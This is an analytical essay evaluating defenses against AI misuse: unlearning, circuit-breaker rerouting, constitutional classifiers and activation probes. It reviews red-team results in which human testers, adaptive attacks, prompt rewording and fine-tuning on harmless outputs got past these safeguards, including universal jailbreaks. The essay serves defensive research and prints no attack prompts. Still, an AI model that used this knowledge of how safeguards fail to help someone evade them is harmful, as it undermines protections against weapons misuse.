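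An attacker can go further and use the harmless answers as training material. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, fine-tuned open-weight models on several thousand harmless answers from a guarded model. This takes prompt access to the guarded model, the weights of an open one and the cost of a fine-tuning run. After that, the attacker no longer needs the guarded model. They then compared the open models' performance on eight chemical weapons tasks, using the following measure:

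share of gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (strong model's score − score before)

The strong model in this formula is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. If it scored 3, for example, and training raised the open model from 1 to 2, the open model would have recovered half of the gap. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 39% of the gap on average across the tasks. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained it on its own answers or on textbooks instead, the gains were small or negative, so the strong model's answers contributed something that those sources did not.

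The figure of 39% of the gap recovered comes from a language model's scores when comparing written procedures. Nobody carried the procedures out, so the figure doesn't measure how close an attacker is to a weapon. The model's preferences matched those of human experts in 88% of comparisons, but it caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had deliberately inserted, and a single mistake can make a whole procedure useless. The experiment gives good evidence that harmless answers can improve a dangerous capability, but much weaker evidence about how much real danger this adds.

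Training on harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on a comparable set of harmless ones recovered 33.7%. A perfect trigger would therefore remove about a third of the attacker's gain by confining them to the harmless set. But the quality of the guarded model mattered more than the safeguards. Training on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus, a newer model, recovered 71.1% of the gap to the same older reference model, more than training on the older model's harmful answers did.

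Premise 1 still holds in these experiments, since the attacker works only with what the models return. The step from premise 2 to the conclusion is mistaken because it equates "harmful content" with "content that helps someone do harm." A trigger can at best recognize the first, because the second includes a great deal of ordinary programming and science. Zou and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they say their method targets content a model should never produce.

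### Whether deletion avoids the objection

Deleting only the hazardous knowledge does not avoid the objection. The model can still write sound code and answer harmless science questions, and the attackers used answers of that kind. The proof about models A and B applies here too. If both models return the same harmless answers, an attacker who trains a third model on those answers gets the same result in either case. The objection therefore counts against the claim that a reliable trigger is enough to prevent misuse, but not against the claim that it is as good as narrow deletion.

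A suppressed model might answer related harmless questions better, because the knowledge it keeps may help with those too. That would give narrow deletion a small advantage. The two papers tested models protected by refusal training and, in one experiment, by filters, so they don't compare a suppressed model with one that lacks the knowledge.

A developer could avoid more of the problem by also deleting related harmless knowledge. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the gain depended on how closely the harmless material resembled the harmful subject. The closest material recovered 33.7% of the gap, while material from three more distant scientific fields recovered between 7% and 17%. They consider this somewhat promising for defenders, because it suggests that a developer would have to remove one neighboring area of harmless ability rather than science in general. That would still take useful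 knowledge away from many honest users. Preventing the coding attacks this way would take away even more, since the strong model contributed the ability to program, which few developers would delete.

A broader trigger is the equivalent remedy for suppression, but it would burden honest users about as much and be easier to get around. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried their method on a system whose filters were so broad that they blocked 99.9% of the original harmless questions. After changing how they collected the answers, they recovered 49.0% of the gap with the filtered system, compared with 47.2% using an unfiltered model and the original type of questions. The filters had missed related content that looked different on the surface. A model that lacked the neighboring ability could not supply it under any description, so broad deletion does have an advantage over a broad trigger that misses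 things. That advantage depends on premise 3 failing, and it would disappear if the trigger recognized the ability wherever it appeared.

### Three claims of different strength

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The strongest is that interrupting harmful output is equivalent to deleting harmful knowledge. The WMDP paper came close to this claim in its argument about jailbreaks, though it was more cautious elsewhere. Zou and colleagues write of removing "intrinsic model hazards", by which they mean a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. Their claim is about outputs, although the phrase sounds like deletion, so it can be true even if the knowledge remains in the weights.

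Critics have mostly attacked the claim of equality. The strict definition of unlearning in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* rules it out. Even the ideal password model would fail that standard, because supplying the password would recover the information. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* disputes that unlearning differs fundamentally from ordinary safety training. Sondej ranks suppression of behavior lowest, removal from the weights or resistance to low-effort attacks in the middle, and resistance to every possible fine-tuning attack highest. For unwanted tendencies, he recommends aiming for the middle level because the highest may be too demanding.

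A more limited claim is that interruption is enough for closed models. The WMDP paper's defense of RMU fits this claim best. Sondej makes a similar concession, but only if the suppression is robust, and he was discussing tendencies. The limited claim depends on all four premises and on "enough" meaning "as good as deleting the same knowledge". If "enough" instead means that a user can no longer get meaningful help with causing harm, the experiments with harmless answers count against the claim even when the trigger is perfect.

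The most modest claim is that interruption is a useful layer among several. Zou and colleagues make this claim too, though they also use stronger language. They propose combining rerouting with classifiers that read the model's activations, and say that rerouting works with existing monitoring. Someone can accept this claim while rejecting both of the stronger ones. It requires only that interruption stop some harmful replies that the other safeguards would let through, and that its side effects for honest users be acceptable.

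## Whether the trigger holds against attackers who can only write prompts

Premise 3 is that the trigger responds to harmful content regardless of the prompt that led to it. The best evidence for this dates from 2024 and comes mostly from models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Results on HarmBench

HarmBench is a public benchmark for jailbreaks. It combines a list of harmful requests, on subjects from harassment to hacking, with automated attacks. A language model judges whether each reply fulfills the request, and an attack's success rate is the share of requests for which it gets a reply that does.

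In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou and colleagues used HarmBench to test rerouting on two models, first with plain requests and then with nine attacks. They checked the judge's verdicts by hand. Rerouting cut the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions in conversation, hardly changed, going from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral.

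These averages mix attackers with very different access. Sorting the published results by what the attacker needs gives a clearer picture:

| What the attacker needs | Llama-3-8B, before and after rerouting | Mistral-7B, before and after rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's outputs (average of six tests, including plain requests) | 13.3% → 2.4% | 69.7% → 10.0% |
| Gradients to find the prompt, but only text to use it | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
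| Control over how the reply begins | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| Direct access to the model's internals (average of two attacks) | 85.8% → 9.2% | 82.9% → 11.0% |

Gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output, and computing them requires the weights. Some providers of closed models let users write the start of a reply, but someone who can only write prompts is limited to the tests in the first row. On those tests, rerouting reduced attack success on Llama by about 82%, a large effect, but smaller than the 90% reduction across all ten tests. Llama's refusal training already stopped most outputs-only attacks, so rerouting had fewer left to stop. It made more difference to Mistral, which complied with 57.8% of the plain requests before rerouting and 4.9% after.

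An average over attacks also understates the danger, because a real attacker can pick whichever attack works best. In the first row, the most effective attack still succeeded on 7.5% of requests to the rerouted Llama and 23.3% to the rerouted Mistral. In both cases, that attack used another language model to improve the prompt.

Zou and colleagues also rerouted a model that accepts images. They altered images using the model's gradients, paired them with 133 harmful requests, and found that rerouting reduced compliance by 84%. This supports premise 3 in a way the text results cannot, because the attack used images to elicit harmful content and the trigger still usually stopped it.

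The early evidence for RMU is much weaker. It is mainly the failed automated search in the WMDP paper, which covered only two prompts. Li and colleagues called the experiment "qualitative", and they had edited both prompts slightly so that the original model would refuse them. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that the standard version of this search can make any noise-based method look more robust than it is. This fits the earlier explanation that RMU leaves the search without useful gradients.

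### Why a fixed set of attacks cannot establish the premise

Most of these tests are static, meaning they use attacks that predate the defense without adapting them to it. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defense works and spends time and computing power looking for its weaknesses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adaptive evaluations support a claim of robustness. They point out that researchers defending image classifiers learned this a decade ago, after slightly modified versions of known attacks broke one published defense after another.

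The model learned its trigger from a limited set of examples. Harmful text that resembles those examples sets it off, but the same content expressed in an unfamiliar way may not. An adaptive attacker looks for such wording.

Suppose a trigger misses one in a thousand ways of phrasing harmful requests. A static test with 240 randomly chosen phrasings has about a 79% chance of finding no failures (0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.79), and the defender could then honestly report an attack success rate of zero. An attacker who tries 3,000 random phrasings has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If the attacker can learn from attempts that nearly worked, far fewer may be enough.

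Testing defenses only against an attack that one of them was trained to resist can make the weaker defense look stronger. Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had trained to resist one gradient-based attack. That attack succeeded on 7.8% of requests to this model, compared with 11.2% for the rerouted one. But another attack, which needs no gradients, succeeded on 68.7% of requests to this model, compared with 17.5% for the rerouted one.

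Rerouting does not use attack prompts in training, so it avoids the most obvious form of this problem, but not all of it. Zou and colleagues chose their training settings by checking performance on static attack cases from HarmBench's validation set, so the settings suited attacks that people already knew about. The final results still show that the trigger carries over to requests outside its training data and to several kinds of attack, but they can't show how it performs against someone who studies it and looks for gaps.

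A developer could respond by making the trigger more sensitive, but that affects ordinary users. Even at the published settings, the share of ordinary conversations in which Llama-3-8B wrongly refused or broke off rose from 2.2% to 6.2% after rerouting.

### What human testers and adaptive attacks found

Two months after the circuit-breaker paper, Nathaniel Li, who had also led the WMDP paper, and a group mostly at Scale AI published a test with human attackers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers used a chat window and could hold conversations of any length. They could not see the model's internals or its token probabilities, and they could not write the start of its reply. These conditions match almost exactly those of the attacker in premise 3.

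Each tester had at most 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers worked on a request independently. An attack counted as successful only if both the reviewers and a language model classified the reply as answering the request. The test used 240 HarmBench requests and four defenses, all built on Llama-3-8B. They included plain rerouting and Cygnet, a model in which Zou and colleagues had combined rerouting with other ways of controlling activations.

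In the original evaluation, every text-based attack failed against Cygnet, but the human testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. Their success rate against plain rerouting was lower, but still at least 19.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Cygnet had looked stronger than plain rerouting under automated attack but was weaker against people, so the benchmark had ranked the two defenses in the wrong order.

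Nasr and colleagues tested rerouting again in October 2025, along with eleven other defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. An automated adaptive attack succeeded in 100% of their HarmBench tests against rerouting. They checked all their successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker that learns from a judge's scores can learn to fool the judge instead of the defense.

Their explanation of this result is less convincing than the result itself. They group rerouting with defenses that train on existing attacks, and say the failures occur because such defenses generalize poorly to new attacks. But rerouting uses harmful replies as its examples and was designed to avoid training on particular attacks. More likely, the model can write harmful text that differs enough from those replies that it doesn't activate the trigger. That would be a more serious problem for premise 3,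 which assumes that harmful content looks much the same inside the model however a user asks for it.

The results for RMU are more mixed. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland made simple changes to the wording and layout of WMDP questions, which an attacker could do with access only to the prompt. The best of these changes about doubled the biology accuracy of the RMU models, from 14.6% to 29.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 10.8% to 21.3% for Llama-3-8B. Before unlearning, the two models scored 66.3% and 71.0%.

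This doubling is less damaging to RMU than it sounds, because the new wording mostly got the model to answer more often. Doshi and Stickland counted a missing or unusable answer as wrong, so a model can score below the 25% expected from guessing. They also published accuracy on only the questions that the model answered, which for Zephyr fell from 39.1% to 32.1%, a little better than guessing. Dividing the overall accuracy by this figure shows that the model answered about 37% of the questions at first and 91% after the change. The paper's larger increases, of more than tenfold, were for another unlearning method.

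RMU did worse when Doshi and Stickland used it to suppress biology as a whole, training on Wikipedia articles. The best prompt raised Llama's accuracy on general biology questions from 13.6% to 37.6%, while the original model scored 69.6%. So the trigger may be harder to keep reliable for a broad subject than for a narrow one.

Li, Han and colleagues also had their testers attack an RMU model. The researchers rewrote 43 WMDP biology questions so that the model had to answer in its own words, and graded the answers by hand. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and found half an hour too short, so they could choose which questions to attempt and spend as long as they liked on them. They stopped after 240 hours in total. Their success rate was 39.6 percentage points higher than that of the best automated attack, so they recovered answers to about two fifths of the questions or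 more. This success rate was still lower than for any of the defenses tested on HarmBench, but the tasks and grading procedure were different.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports the largest recovery of accuracy lost to RMU using prompts alone. Łucki and colleagues found text that raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9% when added to the prompt. The unprotected model scored 64.4%, so the attack recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy. The same kind of attack raised the accuracy of a model with ordinary refusal training on these subjects from 27.9% to 49.0%, recovering about 58% of the loss. RMU therefore had no advantage over refusal training against this attack, despite the hope that interfering with the capability itself would give stronger protection than refusing.

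### The defenders' replies

A defender can object that many of these attackers had more access than premise 3 allows. Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find their text, even though anyone could type it in afterwards. Schwinn and Geisler's 2024 re-evaluation of circuit breakers is open to the same objection, since Li, Han and colleagues list it among the gradient-based attacks. But the objection also applies to half of the favorable evidence. Rerouting's good results against attacks on its internals provide little evidence about prompt-only users, so a defender can't count them in support of premise 3 while setting aside the bad results from attackers with similar access.

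The objection is also weaker because attackers sometimes find a prompt on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Researchers had shown that this works against ordinary refusal training before the circuit-breaker paper appeared. It may work less well against derailing models, because two developers who use different examples will probably produce triggers with different gaps, and a prompt that evades one trigger may not evade the other. An attacker would have the best chance when a developer releases one version of a model openly and runs a similar one as a service.

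The human tests avoid this objection because the testers had only a chat window. A defender can point out that Zou and colleagues claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations. Among the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.6% took more than one turn. That is a fair defense of the paper, but it doesn't support premise 3, because chatbot users can send as many messages as they like. The training examples for rerouting were short requests and replies, so training on longer conversations might extend the trigger to some of the cases it now misses.

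A more important reply is that an attack that succeeds in a laboratory may be of little use to a criminal. Reviewers of a HarmBench attack judge whether the model's output answers the request, which is a lower standard than whether someone could follow it successfully. The two standards are nearly the same for a threatening message, but they can differ greatly for a technical procedure, because one wrong step may make it fail.

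The RMU results give this reply some support. Łucki and colleagues measured the recovered accuracy with multiple-choice questions, which do not show whether the model could explain anything. They report that some of the added texts recovered most of the knowledge measured this way without restoring the model's ability to hold a conversation. Other texts restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The researchers could check the answers against a key, but an attacker who needed the model's help would have trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

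Still, a defender cannot rely on this too heavily. Premise 2 was that the user receives nothing usable, and a fluent answer that is sometimes right is more useful than gibberish. An attacker could also ask the same question in several ways and keep the answers that agree, or check the answers against published papers. Human testers also got correct answers from the RMU model in its own words, so the knowledge can be extracted in forms other than multiple-choice answers.

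Critics point to deletion as the alternative. Attackers could try the same prompts on a model without the knowledge, but they would find nothing. A gap in the trigger matters only because the model still has the knowledge. The WMDP scores give a rough idea of how much remains. A model that knew nothing relevant would score about 25% however the questions were phrased. The 53.9% that Łucki and colleagues obtained is well above that, but the 29.3% that Doshi and Stickland obtained with simple rewording is not.

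This comparison works for specialist knowledge, but not for everything in HarmBench, which also includes harassment and bullying. Deleting a body of facts would not stop a model from writing abusive messages, because that ability is part of its general ability to write. For such harms, the main defenses to compare are refusal, interruption and filters.

### Occasional failure and cheap failure

Read literally, premise 3 is false for the models researchers have tested. People using only a chat window got harmful replies from rerouted models and correct answers from an RMU model. But a defense that sometimes fails may still stop most people if each failure takes the attacker enough effort to produce.

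Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. In their view, nobody should call a defense secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary chips can overcome it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a claim of robustness, but their 100% figure doesn't measure how much computing power an attack needs. That amount matters a great deal to an attacker without a cluster, and so does the attack's visibility. The standard gradient-based search makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. Nobody would see these queries on the attacker's own hardware, but the operator of a closed service would almost certainly notice them.

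In the human tests, a successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average against plain rerouting and 16.5 minutes against Cygnet. These averages leave out the time testers spent on requests where they failed. Against Cygnet, testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 requests, which is 169 successes and 71 failures. If each failure took the full half-hour and no request needed a second tester, the total comes to about 29 minutes of work per success. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, but still minutes or perhaps an hour, compared with the thousands of years it would have taken to break the password model described earlier.

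Half an hour of an expert's time costs money, and Li, Han and colleagues note that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. Most would-be attackers also have less practice than the testers, who had already worked on at least three leading models before their release. But the testers had to cover 240 different requests, while a criminal usually cares about one or two and can spend days on them. The experiment also set no limit on the number of messages and used no filters outside the model, so the half-hour figure applies to the trigger alone.

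Getting specialist biology answers from a model treated with RMU took more time. A successful attack took 20.5 minutes on average, but the testers spent 240 hours altogether. If they recovered two fifths of the answers, or about 17, they spent about 14 hours per answer, and less if they recovered more. Each answer was a single piece of proxy knowledge, and a working plan would need many. Li and colleagues suspect that people who know the field would do better, which seems likely, although they also need the model less.

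The evidence shows that practiced attackers, at least, can get past rerouting with little effort on general harmful requests. Getting past RMU took moderate effort, and the answers were of doubtful quality. This does not show that RMU is the better method, because the two sets of requests differed in subject and difficulty, and none of these studies tested both defenses with the same questions and testers. Expert biology may be harder to extract from a small model that never learned it well. A larger model would contain more of this knowledge, and extracting it could take more or less effort.

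Getting each answer can also take less work once someone has found an attack. Łucki and colleagues developed their added text on six questions, and it then worked across the biology benchmark. Li, Han and colleagues collected 537 successful conversations and published the prompts, except the most sensitive ones, so that developers could train against them. People who break a defense for other reasons can share their prompts just as easily, and others can then copy them with almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness.

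## How reliable the trigger must be, and what deployed systems rely on

A trigger that sometimes misses can still protect a service if failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. How reliable it must be depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how many answers they need.

### Retries and closed accounts

If a trigger misses one harmful attempt in 1,000 and attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful reply. A simple program can send that many prompts in an afternoon.

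Serious projects usually need more than one answer. Suppose a project needs ten, and a weaker trigger misses one attempt in 100. An attacker with only one try at each question has a 0.01¹⁰ chance of getting all ten answers, which is effectively zero. If the attacker can retry without limit, getting all ten past the same trigger takes 100 attempts per question on average, or 1,000 in all.

Now suppose the developer closes an account after 20 blocked attempts. The chance that the attacker gets at least one answer from an account before it closes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Getting ten answers takes 990 blocked attempts on average, so the attacker goes through about 50 accounts. If opening an account takes a minute, the rule adds less than an hour to the project. If each account needs a new verified identity that takes two days to arrange, it adds about 100 days.

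Whether interruption is enough therefore depends on how reliable the trigger is and on whether retries are limited. Neither RMU nor rerouting limits retries. After the model derails, a user can keep trying against the same defense unless the developer's service records the derailments and acts on them.

### Where independence fails

Real attempts are not independent, and sometimes this helps the defender. Suppose an attacker needs answers to all ten questions. If nine get through once in 100 tries and the tenth only once in 1,000, the average total rises from 1,000 attempts to 1,900, and more than half of those attempts go to the tenth question.

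A more common worry is that one success leads to others. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. Suppose one strategy in 1,000 works, and any strategy that works once works on every question. To get ten answers, an attacker needs about 1,000 tries for the first and one for each of the other nine, compared with about 10,000 tries in total if the attempts were independent. Someone who gets the strategy from another person needs only ten attempts, none of them blocked, so a rule that closes accounts after blocked attempts never applies.

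Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had given the testers, including in longer sessions where the model carried out tasks itself.

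The same problem limits the benefit of adding safeguards. Two safeguards that each miss one attempt in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If the same disguises fool both, they will still miss one in 100.

### Classifiers that stop a reply

Developers of closed models can interrupt harmful output without training the model to derail. They run a separate program, called a classifier, that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and cut off the reply when the estimate gets too high. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-documented system of this kind in 2025.

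The "constitution" in its name is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the system should block and allow. A language model writes thousands of example prompts and replies for each rule, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. Anthropic then fine-tunes two language models, each no larger than the guarded model, on the examples. One reads the user's prompt. The other estimates, after every token the guarded model writes, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

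Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system worked but could only attack it by writing prompts. For each strategy they reported, they could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons it got the system to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six.

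But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper system to guard against chemical weapons misuse, with a longer list of permitted subjects, and tested it only with automated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model with its ordinary safety training and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. So the system with a tolerable refusal rate and running cost was not the one that people spent thousands of hours testing.

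A smaller comparison for the prototype used a sample of the testers' own prompts. These succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the classifier that reads prompts, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is low, probably because the testers had changed their questions to get past the classifiers.

As with derailment, the user keeps whatever the model wrote before the interruption. When Sharma and colleagues cut replies off where the later system would have stopped them, about 1.2% of all jailbreak attempts had already revealed something harmful. In the prototype, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the alarm, and one tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the error.

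To connect their results with real harm, Sharma and colleagues imagine a scientific project in which every one of N steps has to succeed. They assume that a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of success at a step and a partial answer 50%. Their most successful tester suggests that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise. The average chance per step is then:

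0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, an attacker's probability of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with an unprotected model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with the protected model. Sharma and colleagues simulated the same process and found a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

They warn that this is only an illustration, and most of the reduction comes from assuming that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that one attacker in 100 has a universal jailbreak and the others get nothing. The average chance of success then falls only 100-fold, however many steps the project has. Attackers can also ask follow-up questions when a step goes wrong.

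### Detectors that read activations

Further testing exposed a weakness in the 2025 design. One classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the reply, so they could miss an exchange that was harmful as a whole but looked harmless in each half. Attacks on this design tended to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does not treat this loss as a reliable safeguard, because the large difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find attacks that reduce capability less.

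Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more expensive, so they looked for a cheap way to decide which exchanges needed it. They settled on a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads the guarded model's activations. For each token, it multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight w and adds the results to a constant b:

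score = w · activation + b

A positive score indicates harm. A single odd token can score high by accident, so the probe averages the scores of neighboring tokens. In training, the window was 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is (10 − 30)/16 = −1.25, and the probe raises no alarm.

Each training conversation has one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same harmless words before one turns harmful, and an ordinary loss would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a loss that gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without penalty, but the loss heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

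The probe uses activations that the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In their final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an exchange classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. This combination works better than two text classifiers because a probe and a text classifier make fewer of the same errors.

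For each of four designs, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost relative to the first design | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
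| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in the last row are large and easy to verify. The 3.5% is a percentage of the earlier classifiers' compute, not the model's. If those classifiers used about as much compute as the ones in the 2025 paper, the new system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

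The improvement in robustness is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. If this system had been only as strong as the first design, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

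No one in the paid program found an attack on either of the last two designs that got all eight questions answered. But a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. A reward program measures only what its participants can do for the money, so a determined attacker may achieve more.

### A trigger outside the weights and one inside them

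A developer can update an outside classifier without changing the model. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. A probe is less portable because it reads the activations of one model, so the developer has to train a new one for each new model. A trigger inside the weights also needs retraining, and the developer must then check that the model has kept its ordinary abilities.

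An outside classifier is also easy to switch off for people with a good reason to ask dangerous questions. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it lets some users bypass its classifiers after checking by hand that their organization is legitimate and has adequate information security. A developer using derailment could also make such exceptions. Rerouting would let the developer serve vetted users without the added matrices, while RMU would require keeping a second copy of the model.

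Each alarm from an outside classifier can count towards closing an account, which limits retries in a way the trigger alone does not. But false alarms are not spread evenly across honest users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, an average user would need about 40,000 queries to accumulate 20 alarms, while a virologist who triggers one in every 20 queries would reach 20 after 400. Sharma and colleagues found more false alarms on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate text classifiers did. A strict rule for closing accounts therefore needs a way to vet specialists.

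The one practical advantage of a trigger inside the weights on the developer's own servers is that detection and derailment happen in the same computation, so the error that gave users 128 extra tokens could not occur. If someone steals the weights, the outside classifiers no longer protect the model, but the thief still has to remove the trigger.

Sharma and colleagues say it is unclear whether methods that alter a model's internals, including rerouting, could match their classifiers against universal jailbreaks. Nobody has compared the two kinds of defense using the same testers and the same questions. Experienced testers typically needed only minutes to succeed against rerouting, but they had to get an answer to just one request at a time, which is much easier than finding a single strategy that works on eight or ten.

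### Turning attacker effort into an estimate of risk

Thirty hours of work may deter some attackers but not others. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use one to turn testing results into an estimate of harm. The example involves a hypothetical developer and novice attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

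Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid testers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered after a given amount of work. Closing accounts would keep interrupting the test, so testers keep theirs, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds the time it would take to replace it. A second group of testers measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

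The next step is a model of what the delay does to an attacker. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker makes per day with an unprotected model, and let E(r) be the extra time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. If p(t) is the chance of success after time t, then:

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

The attacker's chance of success after a given number of answers is the same, but getting those answers takes longer. The yearly risk is the number of people who try, times the damage from one success, times their average chance of success. That average depends on how long people are willing to keep trying.

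Suppose ten people a year start a project that needs 100 answers from a model. At five answers a day, they finish in 20 days with an unprotected model, and each then has a 10% chance of success. Nine of them would give up after 30 days, while one would persist for 120. Without safeguards, all ten finish, and an average of one a year succeeds. If safeguards add 80 days, only the persistent person finishes, and the average falls to 0.1. If that person would have had a 1% chance without any model, the protected model adds 0.09 successes a year.

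A model that lacked the knowledge would add no successes by this route, so in this example suppressing the knowledge instead of deleting it adds 0.09 successes a year. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on the damage from a success and the benefits of keeping the knowledge.

A universal jailbreak would reduce E(r) to almost nothing, and the average would climb back towards one success a year, though not at once, because the project still takes weeks. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk crossed the developer's threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. Their developer keeps testing after release and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough. Anthropic's 2025 account describes measures with the same purpose. The company pays people who report universal jailbreaks,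 monitors forums and black markets for others, and has prepared several ways to respond quickly.

The argument works only for slow projects. Clymer and colleagues say that the argument is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and that they have no answer yet for harms that happen faster than a developer can react. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It assumes that the language model helps only by saving time, and it leaves out experts and well-funded groups. Still, to use the calculation, a developer must state how long an attack takes, how long attackers persist and how quickly the developer will respond, and outsiders can then dispute each number.

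### What developers claimed in 2026 and what outsiders found

By the autumn of 2026, the leading developers described their safeguards as layered. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September, OpenAI listed refusal training, classifiers around the model, and later review of recorded conversations. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyberattacks. It is also more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk.

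OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a substantial improvement, but 8.5% of requests still got through. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, someone with 20 tries would get past the refusals at least once about 83% of the time. Such a rate is acceptable only if other layers catch most of what gets through, or if attackers can't keep trying.

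The next release showed why the layers matter. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the two models reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also said it had noticed that the models had become easier to jailbreak, and had then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

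SecureBio, an outside group, had found a related problem in biology. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards. When OpenAI switched off the biological classifiers around the model, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although previous models had refused them without the classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test. Versions with all the safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have noticed the fault.

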